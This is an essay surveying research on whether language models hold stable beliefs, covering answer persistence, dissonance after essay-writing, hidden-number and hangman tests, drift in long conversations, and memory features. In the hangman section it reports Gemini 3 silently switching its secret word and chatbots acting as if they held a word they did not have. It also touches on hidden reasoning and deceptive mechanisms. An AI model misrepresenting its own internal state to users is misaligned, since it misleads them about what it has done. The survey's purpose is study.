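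The more confident Gemma was in its first answer, the less often it changed that answer, and the relation was nearly linear. The second context contained neither the first answer nor Gemma's confidence in it, so this relation must have come from the weights and the repeated question, which counts against M3.

Ni and Zou found something similar inside their models. To complete "the capital of the country where the Sagrada Familia is located", a model has to get from the church to Spain and from Spain to Madrid, though nobody mentions Spain. They used a method that translates a model's internal activity into the words it is inclined to produce. Even when a model could not see its first answer and went along with the others' wrong answer, the unspoken middle step showed up 25 to 43 percentage points more often than an unrelated name in the four models. Ni and Zou call this a represented premise,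 not a belief, but it does show that the weights supply the same material again while the stated answer changes.

This evidence against M3 is limited because the latitude question had the same wording and option letters both times. A preference for the letter "a" would make the two answers agree, just as knowledge of geography would. Agreement under these conditions shows that Gemma's answers are repeatable, but M1 requires more than repeatability for a credence.

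### When a visible answer does not keep a model steady

Seeing its own answer does not always make a model stick to it. In *Confidence in the Reasoning of Large Language Models* (2025), Pawitan and Holmes used persistence as a measure of confidence, on the assumption that a confident model will keep its answer when someone tells it to reconsider. The first answer stayed in view throughout. On a set of questions about what caused what, these were the shares of answers that each model kept:

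| Model | After "Please think again carefully" | After a question about its confidence and an explanation that double-checking is routine |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 83% | 98% |
| GPT-4-turbo | 39% | 65% |
| Mistral Large 2 | 13% | 98% |

Mistral would seem to have hardly any confidence in its answers under the first request and a great deal under the second. Pawitan and Holmes infer that these models had no internally coherent sense of confidence.

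A milder reading is that a bare request to think again suggests the answer was wrong, and the explanation removes that suggestion. The models had also just stated their confidence, which was usually high, and this gave them another earlier answer to be consistent with. On both readings, persistence is a poor measure of credence because it depends on what the request implies and on what else the model has already said.

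A visible answer also influences a model's answers to other questions. Armstrong (2026), in *Written Once, Read Differently*, put "Yes" or "No" in a model's reply to a question such as "Is chess a sport?" and measured the effect on a different question, such as whether chess is physically demanding. In 21 of 22 open models, changing the first answer moved the probability of "Yes" on the second question by 6 to 22 percentage points on average. Most answers moved toward the first answer in some models and away from it in others.

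Answers that move in opposite directions can be consistent, since someone who calls chess a sport has less reason to call it mainly a hobby. But the meaning of the questions can't explain why one small Qwen model's results depended so much on its instructions. Only 12% of its pairs of answers moved in the same direction when it was told to answer as a member of the public taking a survey, compared with 81% when it was told to be a helpful assistant.

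Armstrong also found that much of this influence passes through one pattern of internal activity. Suppressing that pattern removed at least 86% of the effect in the 19 models with chat training, and 16 of those still gave the same answer to at least 90% of the questions when asked each one alone. This suggests that in most models, the influence of an earlier answer is largely separate from the process that produces an answer without one. A researcher studying that process has to exclude the influence of earlier answers.

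### An essay that changes later ratings

A longer record can shift the attitudes a model expresses. Psychologists have known for decades that people who write an essay against their own view often move towards what they wrote, especially if they feel they chose to write it. In *Kernels of Selfhood*, Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-4o for this effect with essays about Vladimir Putin.

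In their first study, GPT-4o wrote 50 essays in favour of Putin, 50 against him and 50 about the normal distribution. After each essay, the researchers said the next task was unrelated and told the model to ignore the essay and use its broad knowledge to rate Putin on four seven-point scales. Compared with the essays about the normal distribution, favourable essays raised the ratings by 2.2 standard deviations and hostile ones lowered them by 1.8.

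The second study, with 900 essays, varied whether GPT-4o appeared to have a choice. Half of the prompts ordered it to write a particular essay. The others said it could choose freely, but that one kind would be more useful. The difference in ratings between favourable and hostile essays was 3.2 standard deviations under orders and 4.2 with the apparent choice. Differences in essay quality, as rated by Claude 3.5, did not explain the effect of choice.

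Lehr and colleagues call these effects enormous by the standards of research on people. The comparison is misleading, as it was with the guilt ratings, because the standard deviation here measures only the variation among GPT-4o's replies.

They take the effect of choice as a sign that GPT-4o has something that functions like a human self, but leave open how closely the mechanism resembles the human one. They also raise a simpler explanation, that favourable text in a context makes later text more favourable, and object that this would not predict an effect of choice. It could still explain most of the shift. The gap between the two kinds of essay was 1.76 on the study's scale when GPT-4o was told which to write, about three quarters of the 2.32 gap when it could choose.

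Cummins and colleagues make this point in a published criticism, *Cognitive dissonance in large language models is neither cognitive nor dissonant*. They showed that the tone of an essay affects GPT-4o's ratings whoever wrote it. They argue that the model is responding to the content of its prompt, and that apparently irrelevant features of a prompt, which could include the offer of a choice, often have large effects. *Reply to Cummins et al* (2025), by Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues, rejects this argument with new data. It also stresses that Lehr and colleagues had claimed only that GPT-4o mimics the human effect.

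The criticism may be compatible with the finding that Gemma favours an answer only when it is presented as its own, although the two seem to conflict. An essay's arguments and tone can influence a reader regardless of who wrote it, while a single-letter answer gives the reader only its source to go on.

Neither side's account implies that GPT-4o forms a lasting new attitude. Researchers had to run experiments to learn whether people with amnesia keep a preference after forgetting the choice behind it. With GPT-4o, the answer follows from how the model works. Writing an essay doesn't change its weights, so the shift lasts only as long as the essay is in its context.

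### Do people also repeat what they remember?

People also tend to stick to their earlier answers. Kumaran and colleagues describe an experiment in which people watched a field of moving dots, made an either-or judgement about their direction, and then estimated the direction itself. Their estimates were strongly biased towards the judgement they had just made. Memory also seems to explain some of the repeated answers in the survey studies described earlier.

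Steadiness within an interview is weak evidence of a standing credence in people too, for the same reason, though it is not equally weak. A person who remembers an answer may also remember having had good grounds for it, even if they have forgotten what those grounds were. A woman who looked up Ban Pa Sak on a map last year and recalls only that she settled on 16.8 is right to be more confident because of that memory. Seeing its first answer gave Gemma no such reason for confidence, because the model could still draw on everything that had gone into that answer.

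The other difference is that researchers can hide a model's first answer and measure how much steadiness is left, while with people they can only estimate how much memory contributes. As a result, people are credited with steadiness that researchers can't separate from memory, while models are not. A fair comparison would use models that can still see their first answers. Under that condition, when the question was simply asked again, Gemma changed none of its answers and GPT-4o changed 0.7%, but this reflects their access to what they had already said and doesn't show that their opinions are firmer than ours.

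## A model asked to keep a number in mind

A person can think of a number, keep it to themselves and answer questions about it later. If a language model could do the same, its state would include something that the text of the conversation doesn't determine. That would be a problem for L1, the premise that the prompt is most of what can vary in a model's state.

Huang, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested 17 models in *On the Failure of Latent State Persistence in Large Language Models*. Each conversation began with a request to think of a whole number from 1 to 10 without saying it, followed by a reply in the model's name confirming that it had done so. The researchers then asked whether it was a particular number, using a separate conversation for each number from 1 to 10. They ran each of these ten versions 200 times.

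### Why the ten chances should add up to 1

The test works without anyone knowing the number. Suppose a model picks a number x before the question arrives, and then answers honestly. It may like some numbers more than others, so write P(x = i) for the chance that it picks i. It says yes to "Is it i?" only if x = i, so

P(yes to i) = P(x = i).

The question can't affect a choice that came before it, so the same chances apply in all ten versions. And since the model must have picked one of the ten numbers,

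P(yes to 1) + P(yes to 2) + … + P(yes to 10) = 1.

For 11 of the 17 models, the sum was 0.05 or less. Seven of these answered "no" for every number in all 2,000 conversations, which no one who had a number in mind and answered honestly could do. Huang and colleagues suggest that the models were judging how likely a guess was to be right. A guess at a number from 1 to 10 is usually wrong, so "no" is the more plausible answer to any single question. Models that reason before answering did not reliably do better. The sum was 0.64 for DeepSeek-R1 and 0.03 for OpenAI's o4-mini.

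Three models came fairly close to 1. One was the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, which said yes this often:

| Number | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Times it said yes, out of 200 | 0 | 0 | 8 | 11 | 10 | 40 | 121 | 25 | 1 | 1 | 217 |

The share for 7 is 121 / 200 = 0.605, and the ten shares add up to 217 / 200 = 1.085. Chance could move this sum by about 0.11 either way, so it is compatible with 1. But a model can pass this test without keeping a number in mind. A model that always says yes to 7 and no to everything else gets a sum of exactly 1, and so does one that says yes to every question a tenth of the time. A sum near 1 is therefore very weak evidence that a model has a fixed number, though a sum far from 1 is evidence that it has none or doesn't answer from it.

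This GPT-4o's result was probably a coincidence, because the sum varied widely when Huang and colleagues changed the range. It was 2.18 for numbers from 1 to 3, 2.03 for 1 to 9 and 0.08 for 1 to 20. The preference for 7 doesn't distinguish models from people, who also pick 7 unusually often when asked for a number.

### What all the runs have in common

*From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* makes a more general argument. Its experiment gave two open models, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B, a list of ten options and told them to choose one secretly and reply only "DONE". At that point every conversation with a given model has the same text and weights, so the model is in the same state in all of them. If it later names option 3 in one conversation and option 8 in another, the difference must come from the program's random draw of the answer, not from an earlier choice.

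The two models do not seem to have settled on an option before they answered, since their answers were spread across all ten. A model could silently settle on the same option every time, as Claude settled on "rabbit" before it wrote the second line of its rhyme. The text and the weights would then determine the choice. When the researcher wrote a secret choice into the context, the models gave it about 99.9% of the probability, so they could keep to a choice that was in the text.

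This supports L1. It also changes how we should read *Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026), which followed a model's supposed choice through a whole guessing game. The model had to pick one of ten numbers and answer another model's yes-or-no questions about it. After each answer, the researchers copied the conversation and asked there which number the model had picked, so the question never appeared in the game itself. GPT-4o ran at a temperature of 0 to rule out chance in its replies. Its reported number changed at least once in every game and in 43% of turns, although its answers never contradicted one another. Reasoning versions of other models also changed their number in nearly every game.

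Luo and colleagues describe this as drift in the model's internal beliefs. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* objects that there may have been no belief to drift, because each copy shows only what the model favours once it has read the question. That objection seems right for an arbitrary number. The finding is still a useful warning that a model's answers can be consistent for a whole conversation without any fixed choice behind them.

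### Heavier than an elephant, lighter than a cat

In a second test, Huang and colleagues told GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini to think of an object. They then asked up to 250 questions comparing it with other objects by volume, length, weight, density or hardness. The game ended when none of the 60 objects on the researchers' list fit all the answers, for example, if the model had said its object was both heavier than an elephant and lighter than a cat.

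A player who has a bicycle in mind only has to compare each question with the bicycle, while a player with nothing in mind has to check each answer against all the earlier ones, which gets harder as the game goes on. GPT-4o mini contradicted itself in all 200 games, after 41 questions on average. GPT-4o's average was 75, and it answered all 250 questions without contradicting itself in 13.5% of its games.

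These results are weaker evidence of a missing object than they seem. In a control, Huang and colleagues reminded GPT-4o of its object at every step and also gave it the correct rankings by size, weight and so on. It still contradicted itself in 72.5% of games, after an average of 88 questions. When they gave it the object but not the rankings, the average was 68, lower than when they gave it no object, though it completed more games (21%). They conclude that the main difficulty is keeping an object in mind, but their control suggests that most of the contradictions had other causes, such as bad comparisons or trouble with long conversations.

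### Hangman and a private place to write

In hangman, one player (the host) thinks of a word and the other guesses its letters. Suppose the board shows "_ A _ E" and the next guess is M. The host must say yes if the word is "game" and no if it is "late". A model that has only the public conversation gets the same text in both cases, so it has the same chance of saying yes and can't be right about both words. *LLMs Can't Play Hangman* (Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues, 2026) generalizes this argument, proving that a model without private memory can't host such a game properly.

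The proof assumes that the host could have chosen either word. A model whose weights always led it to "late" could answer correctly, just as a model that always picks 7 passes the number test. GPT-OSS 120B, an open model from OpenAI, favoured the word "planet", but this wasn't enough to make it a reliable host.

Baldelli and colleagues tested four open models by playing four turns and then copying the conversation several times. In one copy they asked the model to reveal its word. In the others they asked whether its word was a particular candidate, using five that all fitted the board, including the one it had revealed. The model passed if it said yes to its own word and no to the rest, and hadn't given the word away earlier. They ran the same test with a model playing a patient with a hidden illness, as practice for medical students. Each range below covers the four models.

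| What the model could draw on | Hangman | Hidden illness |
|---|---|---|
| The public conversation only | 2–12% | 2–26% |
| One of four existing memory systems | 0–14% | 0–50% |
| Private notes, rewritten after every turn | 76–100% | 18–96% |
| All its earlier private reasoning | 82–98% | 16–82% |

The memory systems mostly failed because they look up what somebody said earlier, and nobody had said the word. The notes worked because the model wrote the word down as soon as it chose it. Even with private notes or private reasoning, one model, Qwen3 32B, scored below 20% on the hidden illness, which it often revealed.

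The researchers also played hangman with three commercial chatbots in November 2025. A summary of Gemini 3's private reasoning showed it choosing "GALAXY" in the first turn. When the user guessed A, the next summary gave the secret word as "JUNGLE", and Gemini replied that there was no A. GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 also played as if they had a word, but both admitted they had none when the user pressed them.

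### Models that keep their private reasoning

In these games, the models lost their private reasoning at the end of each turn. Many newer models keep it. OpenAI tells developers that GPT-5.6 models see their reasoning from earlier turns by default, and that models released before them do not. Anthropic's guide *Thinking* lists Claude Opus 4.5, Sonnet 4.6 and their successors among the models that keep reasoning from all earlier turns. Sonnet 4.5, the Claude model in the hangman games, keeps only its reasoning from the current turn.

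A model of the newer kind can write "7" in its reasoning in the first turn and read it again in the fifth. The last row of the table suggests that this would work, although none of these studies tested an OpenAI or Anthropic model that keeps its reasoning by default. It can still fail, because Claude may skip the reasoning when a request looks simple and so never write the number down. The reasoning can also disappear when the conversation switches to another model, for instance from Claude Fable 5.1 to Claude Opus 5.5.

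Huang and colleagues regard written reasoning as a workaround, because the model still can't hold anything in mind without writing it down. This limitation matters less for credence than they suggest. M1 requires a state that exists before the question and outlasts the answer, but it doesn't require that state to be in any particular place.

Private reasoning does make models harder to study. L1 still holds, because the hidden number is text in the context, but the user no longer sees the whole context. Two conversations can look identical and contain different numbers. OpenAI does not show developers the reasoning text, and Anthropic shows a summary at most. A researcher comparing two wordings may therefore mistake an effect of hidden reasoning for an effect of the wording, much as hunger or tiredness can mislead a researcher studying people.

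A model that reasons can also appear to have made an earlier choice when it hasn't. Huang and colleagues tried a magic trick in which a model thinks of four numbers, then follows instructions to copy, move and discard them. If it does this correctly, the last number left always matches one that it set aside earlier. DeepSeek-R1 got this right in all 150 attempts. This doesn't show that R1 had any numbers in mind at the start. The earlier replies in these conversations were fixed text, so R1 could have picked four numbers at the end and worked through the whole trick then.

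### Looking for an unspoken choice inside the model

Researchers can also look for a choice in a model's internal activity, where they have already found planned rhymes and unspoken steps of reasoning. *The Elephant in the Question* (2026) turned internal states of four text-and-image models into pictures. In each model, at least one state from before the answer produced a picture of the object in question, though in one model only one state did.

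In all these examples, the text and the model's knowledge point to a particular word or object, but they don't determine an arbitrary number. Even if a probe found a number, the result would be hard to interpret. *When Does a Language Model Commit?* (2026) points out that a probe can show that information about an answer is available inside a model without showing that the model currently prefers that answer or uses the information to produce it. A trace of 7, for example, might be there only because 7 is a popular number.

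The paper therefore defines commitment by the probabilities the model gives its possible answers. The model commits at the first point, before the answer appears in the text, where its eventual answer is the most probable by a sufficient margin and remains the most probable from then on. Regardless of what a probe finds, a model whose probability is still spread over ten options has not committed to any of them.

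### A secret number and a capital city

M3 is the premise that a model has nothing besides its answers to anchor a credence. A model's failure to keep a number in mind is not good evidence for M3, because an arbitrary choice and a credence about the world make different demands on memory.

Until someone picks a number, 4 is no better an answer than 9. The choice has to happen at a particular moment, and whoever makes it has to store it then or lose it. By contrast, Canberra was Australia's capital before the conversation began, and a model could have learned this in training. It can then give the same answer in every fresh context without storing anything during the conversation.

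We can run the same test on the capital of Australia. In separate conversations, a researcher asks a model whether the capital is Canberra, whether it is Sydney, and so on. A model that knows the answer will say yes to Canberra and no to the others, so the sum will be about 1. The weights are enough to produce this result. The same model might deny every number from 1 to 10, but that would be no reason to doubt its confidence about Canberra. The retired teacher with amnesia would also forget a secret number once distracted, but she would still know the capital.

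The totals of well over 100% in the study by Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues are more damaging. Those questions had right answers, so the model's having no chance to store a choice can't explain the totals.

### Judgments formed during a conversation

Some judgments depend on reasons but were not learned in training. Suppose a model reads letters from two job applicants, Ana and Ben, who do not appear in its training data. The user tells it to decide privately who is better, and it replies that it has decided. Its weights contain no opinion of either applicant, and the number game shows that such a reply is poor evidence that the model has decided.

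But the letters are still in the context, so the model can reach a verdict when asked. A researcher could copy the conversation 100 times and ask each copy for its verdict. If 97 copies name Ana, the letters and the weights almost determine the verdict, and it makes little difference whether the model reached it while reading or only when asked. If 55 name Ana and 45 name Ben, the model probably hadn't decided before the question, even though every copy claimed that it had.

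Even then, the model might have a steady credence of about 0.55 that Ana is better, since someone can have a stable credence without having made a decision. So the missing choice doesn't rule out a credence here either. But as Keeling and Street noted, nobody has explained why the frequency of an answer should match a credence.

People also sometimes make up their minds only when asked, but a person who has reached a verdict on Ana can usually remember it after giving the letters back. If the letters drop out of a model's context, the model loses its verdict too, unless it has written it down. M3 is therefore more plausible for judgments a model forms during a conversation than for what it learned in training. If a new wording changes a model's verdict on Ana, the reason may be that the model had no earlier verdict, but that explanation is much less likely if a new wording changes its answer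 about Canberra.

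## Long conversations that change a model's answers

Ana and Ben were new to the model, but a long conversation can also change its answers to questions it could answer at the start. L4 is the premise that different answers from differently situated subjects are weak evidence. It applies to a model that has read something relevant between answers, but not to one whose answers drift after irrelevant text.

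### Asking before and after

In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked models a question, gave them something to discuss or read, and asked the question again with all of that text still in the context.

In the first half of the study, two models from different families talked for up to ten rounds. Either each defended a side, or one tried to persuade the other with a particular technique, such as citing facts or appealing to empathy. The topics were 30 moral dilemmas and 30 requests that a cautious model might refuse. In one dilemma, street artists want to give a loud performance in a public square, but a city backlog has delayed two of their permits. The model had to choose between allowing the performance under supervision and enforcing the rules.

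GPT-5 switched sides in 54.7% of cases after a debate. This figure counts switches and doesn't say how far the model moved, so the researchers also asked for a rating from 0 (full agreement with one side) to 100 (full agreement with the other). If y₀ is the rating before the debate and y₁ the rating after it, they recorded

s × (y₁ − y₀), where s = 1 if y₀ < 50 and s = −1 if y₀ > 50.

Movement towards the other side is therefore positive, and a model that goes from 80 to 55 scores 25. These were the results for debates:

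| Model | Choices that changed | Average movement in ratings | Actions that changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.7% | 29.2 points | 40.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 44.4% | 18.0 points | 23.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 24.9% | 19.1 points | 40.0% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 24.4% | 13.4 points | 17.8% |

When the other model relied on facts to persuade it, GPT-5 switched in 72.7% of cases.

We should not expect such high rates for questions in general, because Geng and colleagues deliberately chose topics on which models disagree. The topics are also more about what someone should do than about what is true. A model that changes its answer about the street artists may have changed its priorities without changing its confidence in any fact. Similarly, people's answers to the disease problem reflect their preferences more than their credences.

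In the second half of the study, six models answered 51 political questions, such as whether they supported stricter gun control, before and after reading up to 80,000 words of a political text. Seven of the texts leaned conservative and seven progressive. Grok 4, a model from xAI, changed the most, switching 27.2% of its answers on average.

That figure, 27.2%, is the average across 14 texts of the share of the 51 answers that changed after each text. The shares ranged from 13.7% after Simone de Beauvoir's *The Second Sex* to 51.0% after Roger Scruton's *Conservatism*. The abstract attributes the 27.2% to texts from the opposing side, but the average covers both sides. The average was about 34% for the conservative texts and 20% for the progressive ones. Geng and colleagues suggest that the models moved less after progressive texts because they already leaned progressive.

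Grok's ratings moved by about 37 points on average after the conservative texts and by less than a point after the progressive ones, even though it had switched a fifth of its answers after the progressive texts too. So the apparent size of the shift depends heavily on how the researchers asked.

Some of the answers would also have changed without any reading. GPT-4o changed about a third of its answers about latitudes when it answered again without seeing its first answer. Geng and colleagues tested whether the share of changed answers was greater than zero, but a share can't be negative, so random switches alone would push it above zero. The direction of the changes is better evidence that the reading mattered, because models moved, on average, towards the politics of whatever they had read.

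Grok had the philosophy texts only in its context, and its weights stayed the same, although AIhub's *The malleable mind* (2026), a summary by Jiayi Geng, describes it as having been "trained on" conservative philosophy. The shifts were smaller when models researched the web themselves (10.8% for Grok), probably because they kept only short excerpts of what they found.

### Did the models act on their new views?

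If a change of answer reflects a change of belief, it should also affect what a model does. For the moral dilemmas, the researchers gave the model a role, such as a city official, and asked what it would do. Another model then judged which side the reply favoured. For the political questions, they gave the model simulated tools. At an imaginary border checkpoint, it could inspect each traveller's application and had to approve or deny it. One model denied entry to a French business traveller whose documents were missing, and the judge counted this as support for stricter immigration controls. But an official who favours open borders might have made the same decision by following the rules.

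Geng and colleagues say in their abstract that actions changed in line with stated views, but in their detailed discussion they describe the two as partly misaligned. The overall rates of change can't show which description is right. If a model changes 40 of 100 stated views and 40 of 100 actions, the changes may concern the same 40 questions or 80 different ones.

Grok provides the best evidence of a link between stated views and actions. It changed about 48% of its actions after conservative texts and 17% after progressive ones, and its stated views also shifted more after the conservative texts. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro does not fit this pattern. It changed between 23% and 33% of its actions after each text, while the share of stated views that changed ranged from 4% to 33%. Because the rate for actions varied little from text to text, many of those actions might have changed without any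 text.

In response to persuasion, GPT-5 and Claude changed most of their stated views in the early rounds, but their actions kept changing as the conversation went on.

### A direction that separates true answers from false ones

Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, looked at what happens inside a model. They worked mainly with the 27-billion-weight version of Gemma 3. Their method had four steps:

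1. They collected yes-or-no questions about general facts, such as whether sound can travel through a vacuum. "Yes" was the true answer to half of them.
2. They gave Gemma each question twice, once followed by "Yes" and once by "No", and recorded its internal activity as it processed the answer. This activity is a long list of numbers.
3. They fitted a formula that multiplies each number by a coefficient and adds up the results, choosing coefficients that gave true answers high scores and false answers low ones. The coefficients define a direction in the space of possible activity. Lampinen and colleagues checked it on questions they had held back.
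4. They put questions at various points in a conversation and scored the answers again.

Write φ(q, a) for the score of answer a to question q. The margin for a set of questions is

Σ [φ(q, true answer) − φ(q, false answer)],

where the sum runs over the questions. Suppose the true answer to a question scores 3 and the false one −2. The question adds 5 to the margin. If the scores after a conversation are −1 and 2, it adds −3. A negative margin means that the false answers now look truer than the true ones.

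Such a direction may track the answer the model is likely to give rather than the truth, since models are trained to give true answers. To test this, Lampinen and colleagues used a short conversation in which the user says it is "opposite day" and asks for the opposite of every real answer. The model then gives two false replies, including one that all Fortune 500 companies are based in Antarctica. Gemma's margin for general facts turned negative, although the conversation contained no evidence for false claims such as that sound travels through a vacuum.

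They therefore refitted the formula on examples from both ordinary contexts and opposite day, so that the new direction had to give the true answer the higher score in both. They used this direction in the later experiments.

### Where the answers moved and where they held

The researchers then placed two long conversations in Gemma's context as though it had taken part in them. The first, from Shanahan and Singler's work, was about whether the AI was conscious. In the second, the AI explained chakras, which some spiritual traditions regard as energy centres in the body, and ended up describing itself as a god.

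In both cases the margin for general facts stayed roughly where it was, while the margin for questions on the conversation's own topic turned negative. Gemma's accuracy followed the same pattern:

| Questions | Empty context | After the consciousness conversation | After the chakra conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99% | 95% | 95% |
| What kind of system Gemma is | 90% | 87% | 63% |
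| Its consciousness | 86% | 36% | – |
| Chakras | 78% | – | 0% |

The researchers counted "no" as the true answer to "Do you experience qualia?", which asks about subjective experience. Some philosophers would dispute that answer, but the effect was even larger for chakras, where the true answer is less open to dispute.

The result for general facts supports L4. If a long context were enough to disturb any answer, Gemma should have become much worse at elementary science, and it did not. The result also shows that the direction still worked for those questions.

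It is less clear whether the direction still meant the same thing for questions about chakras. In another experiment, the researchers pushed Gemma's activity along a related direction just before it answered. This made Gemma more likely to say yes to questions about chakras when there was no earlier conversation, but less likely after the conversation. We can conclude that the conversation changed Gemma's internal activity as well as its answers, but not that it changed a belief.

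### Four reasons for a change of answer

A conversation can change a model's answer in at least four ways. Suppose a model first says that a museum is closed on Mondays and later says it is open.

| Cause | What happened in between | What it implies about credence |
|---|---|---|
| New evidence | The user pasted in the museum's new timetable | The credence moved, as it should have |
| An instruction | The user asked for the opposite of every true answer | Nothing, because the answer no longer expresses a credence |
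| A role | The model spent an hour playing a hopeless tour guide | Little, because the answer may belong to the character |
| Mere exposure | They chatted about sculpture | The answer moved for no good reason, which counts against a stable credence |

A model can slip into a role without being told to, because of the way a conversation has gone. For example, if its last 20 replies sound like a mystic's, it can keep answering as a mystic.

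Lampinen and colleagues went furthest in separating these causes. Opposite day controls for one kind of instruction, but a direction that survives it could still respond to others. To separate evidence from roles, they used a script in which two copies of a model argue about whether they are conscious. After a few turns, the margin swung back and forth depending on which side was speaking. All the earlier arguments were still in the context, and someone weighing them would not change sides whenever the speaker changed.

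They also replaced the conversations with science fiction that a model had supposedly written at a user's request. A story about a civilisation inside the sun had hardly any effect. A story about a conscious AI that shared Gemma's name had a somewhat larger effect, but still a much smaller one than the conversations. Exposure to a subject is therefore not enough to produce the full reversal. The comparison is imperfect because the stories differ from the conversations in more ways than their label, and a sensible reader would also treat fiction as weaker evidence.

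Lampinen and colleagues conclude that the shifts come from role-playing rather than from a change in what the model knows or believes. Role-playing is the best explanation of the argument experiment, but they tested only a few conversations. They also acknowledge that asking a question may itself change the role the model is playing.

Geng and colleagues' debates combine several possible causes. A model was given new arguments, had to defend a position and had its own earlier statements in its context, which can affect an answer by themselves. The reading experiment is simpler, and the researchers tried to separate its causes by picking ten political topics and six of the texts, then blanking out the sentences most relevant to each topic.

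In tests with three conservative texts, Grok changed 90% of its answers on these topics after reading the full text, and also 90% when the 200 most relevant sentences were removed. Geng and colleagues infer that a text's general framing matters more than its information about the topic. But Grok changed 77% of its answers after reading only the ten most relevant sentences, and 90% after reading only the 200 most relevant, so either those 200 sentences or the rest of the text was enough to produce the full effect. A conservative book shows its politics on nearly every page, so cutting 200 sentences leaves many arguments and many hints about what sort of answer would fit. The test therefore can't separate the effects of evidence, roles and exposure.

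A long text with no bearing on politics would have been a useful control. Neergaard, Qiu and Chersoni (2026), in *Is Length Really A Liability?*, ran a comparable test on three small models. The models answered 999 factual questions with yes, no or "I don't know", either immediately or after up to 20 turns of conversation. When the earlier turns contained only procedural remarks, all three models gave more correct answers relative to wrong ones as the conversation got longer. When the turns contained misleading remarks, one of the three, Qwen2.5, became less accurate as the conversation got longer.

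So conversation without relevant content can change answers, at least in small models, and the excuse in L4 doesn't cover such shifts. But the improvement suggests a problem with the measurement. One DeepSeek model answered only 14% of the questions correctly when it got them immediately. It may have needed some conversation before it could handle the format, in which case its first answers were a poor measure of its knowledge.

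Model size also matters. Gemma's 4-billion-weight version changed little on the topics of the conversations, while the two larger versions showed a clear reversal. But when Li and colleagues tested five models with typing errors and other neutral changes of wording, the largest model changed least. Larger models may respond less to trivial features of a prompt and more to what the conversation is about. If so, their drift in long conversations is not just a stronger form of sensitivity to wording.

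### What the reset shows

When people change their minds, the change often outlasts the conversation. Geng and colleagues cite a 2016 field experiment by David Broockman and Joshua Kalla, in which conversations with door-to-door canvassers durably reduced prejudice against transgender people. When a model changes its answer during a conversation, the change lasts only as long as the context, unless it is saved.

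Suppose a user spends an afternoon persuading a model that the capital of Australia is Sydney. The next user, in a fresh context, gets "Canberra" as often as before. One interpretation is that the model has a background state that the conversation didn't change. On this interpretation, its credence in Canberra stayed high, and its answers about Sydney were an effect confined to that conversation, like something a person says under pressure and takes back the next day.

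The opposite interpretation is that the model never came to believe in Sydney. Someone who is really persuaded does not change back merely because the conversation ends, so a change that disappears without any new reason was only a change in what the model said.

Both interpretations claim too much. The model's return to Canberra in a fresh context is guaranteed, because the afternoon's conversation changed neither the weights nor the text of that context. A model with no credences would return to its old answers just as reliably, so the first interpretation is wrong to treat the return as evidence of a credence.

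The second gives too much weight to how long a change lasts. The retired teacher with amnesia believes the nurse's news about her daughter's visit, though she will soon forget it. Her belief ends because she loses the information. A model that has read the museum's new timetable could likewise have a belief for one conversation, and would lose it when the timetable left its context.

Changes that occur while the earlier text is still in context are more informative. Lampinen and colleagues added one exchange to the end of the chakra conversation. The user says that the model has been undergoing evaluation and asks it to report any problems in its replies, and in a scripted reply the model criticises what it said earlier. The margin for questions about chakras then moved much of the way back towards the true answers.

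The whole earlier conversation was still in the context, so a loss of information can't explain the recovery. The added criticism may count as evidence, but a change of role explains the recovery at least as well. A change based on the timetable should be much harder to reverse. If we asked the model to review its replies critically, it should still say that the museum is open on Mondays.

The second interpretation is therefore plausible for changes that come from a role, but not for changes that come from evidence. The first may also be right, but it needs support from something other than the reset. Gemma's general knowledge stayed steady through two strange conversations, which supports the first interpretation because nothing about how models work guaranteed that steadiness.

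### Notes from earlier conversations

By late 2026, the main assistants carry some things over between conversations. In April 2024, ChatGPT gained "saved memories", notes it wrote during a conversation, usually because the user asked it to. OpenAI's *Dreaming* compares this system to a person who takes a few notes and forgets everything else. A year later, OpenAI added a background process that compiles memories from past chats. The version it released in June 2026 also revises them over time, so "You're going to Singapore in July" becomes "You went to Singapore in July 2026". According to the technology site Thurrott, the older saved memories could contradict one another.

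ChatGPT can also use files and connected apps such as Gmail. According to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, ChatGPT looks for relevant details when they seem likely to help, rather than searching everything for each reply.

Claude's memory is a set of short files, sorted by topic, which Claude updates during a chat. Users can read, edit and delete them. According to Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it*, if a user corrects a company's old name in one file, the correction applies in every later conversation. Subscribers can also ask Claude to search their past chats. Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context* says that, by default, Claude stores nothing about sensitive subjects such as politics and religious beliefs.

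The coding tool Claude Code starts every session with a fresh context, then loads the user's instructions and Claude's own notes. Anthropic warns that Claude treats both as context rather than binding rules, and may choose arbitrarily between conflicting instructions. Developers can also let Claude keep a directory of files that it checks before each task. Anthropic's *Memory tool* describes a standard instruction for Claude to assume that its context might be reset at any moment, and that it could lose any progress it has not written down.

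All of these systems work by putting text back into the context, so L1 still holds. An assistant that uses one is more like a person with amnesia who keeps a diary than someone who remembers. The stored text is mostly about the user's projects, travel plans and preferred writing style, and doesn't record how confident the model is about chakras, for example.

A changed opinion could still reach later conversations through notes. If Claude writes "we concluded that the supplier is unreliable", a later conversation will start from that conclusion, perhaps without the reasons for it. A note can also bring back a role. An assistant that reads "the user likes me to speak as a spiritual guide" may start talking about chakras again without believing any of it. Geng and colleagues measured shifts immediately after the discussion or reading, so their results don't show how much of a shift would carry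 over through notes.

The notes also differ from a person's memory because they influence only conversations with one user or organisation. The user can remove a note's influence by deleting it, which nobody can do with a friend's memory of an argument.

Researchers need to be careful, because a new chat with stored notes is not a fresh context. Even ChatGPT's temporary chats, which create no memories, can use existing ones unless the user chooses the "Unpersonalized" option before starting.

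### When the weights change

Conversations can also change a model's weights, though usually only afterward. OpenAI may use chats from personal accounts to improve its models, unless the user turns this off. Training on one user's conversation could affect the answers millions of others get, whereas a person who changes their mind changes only themselves.

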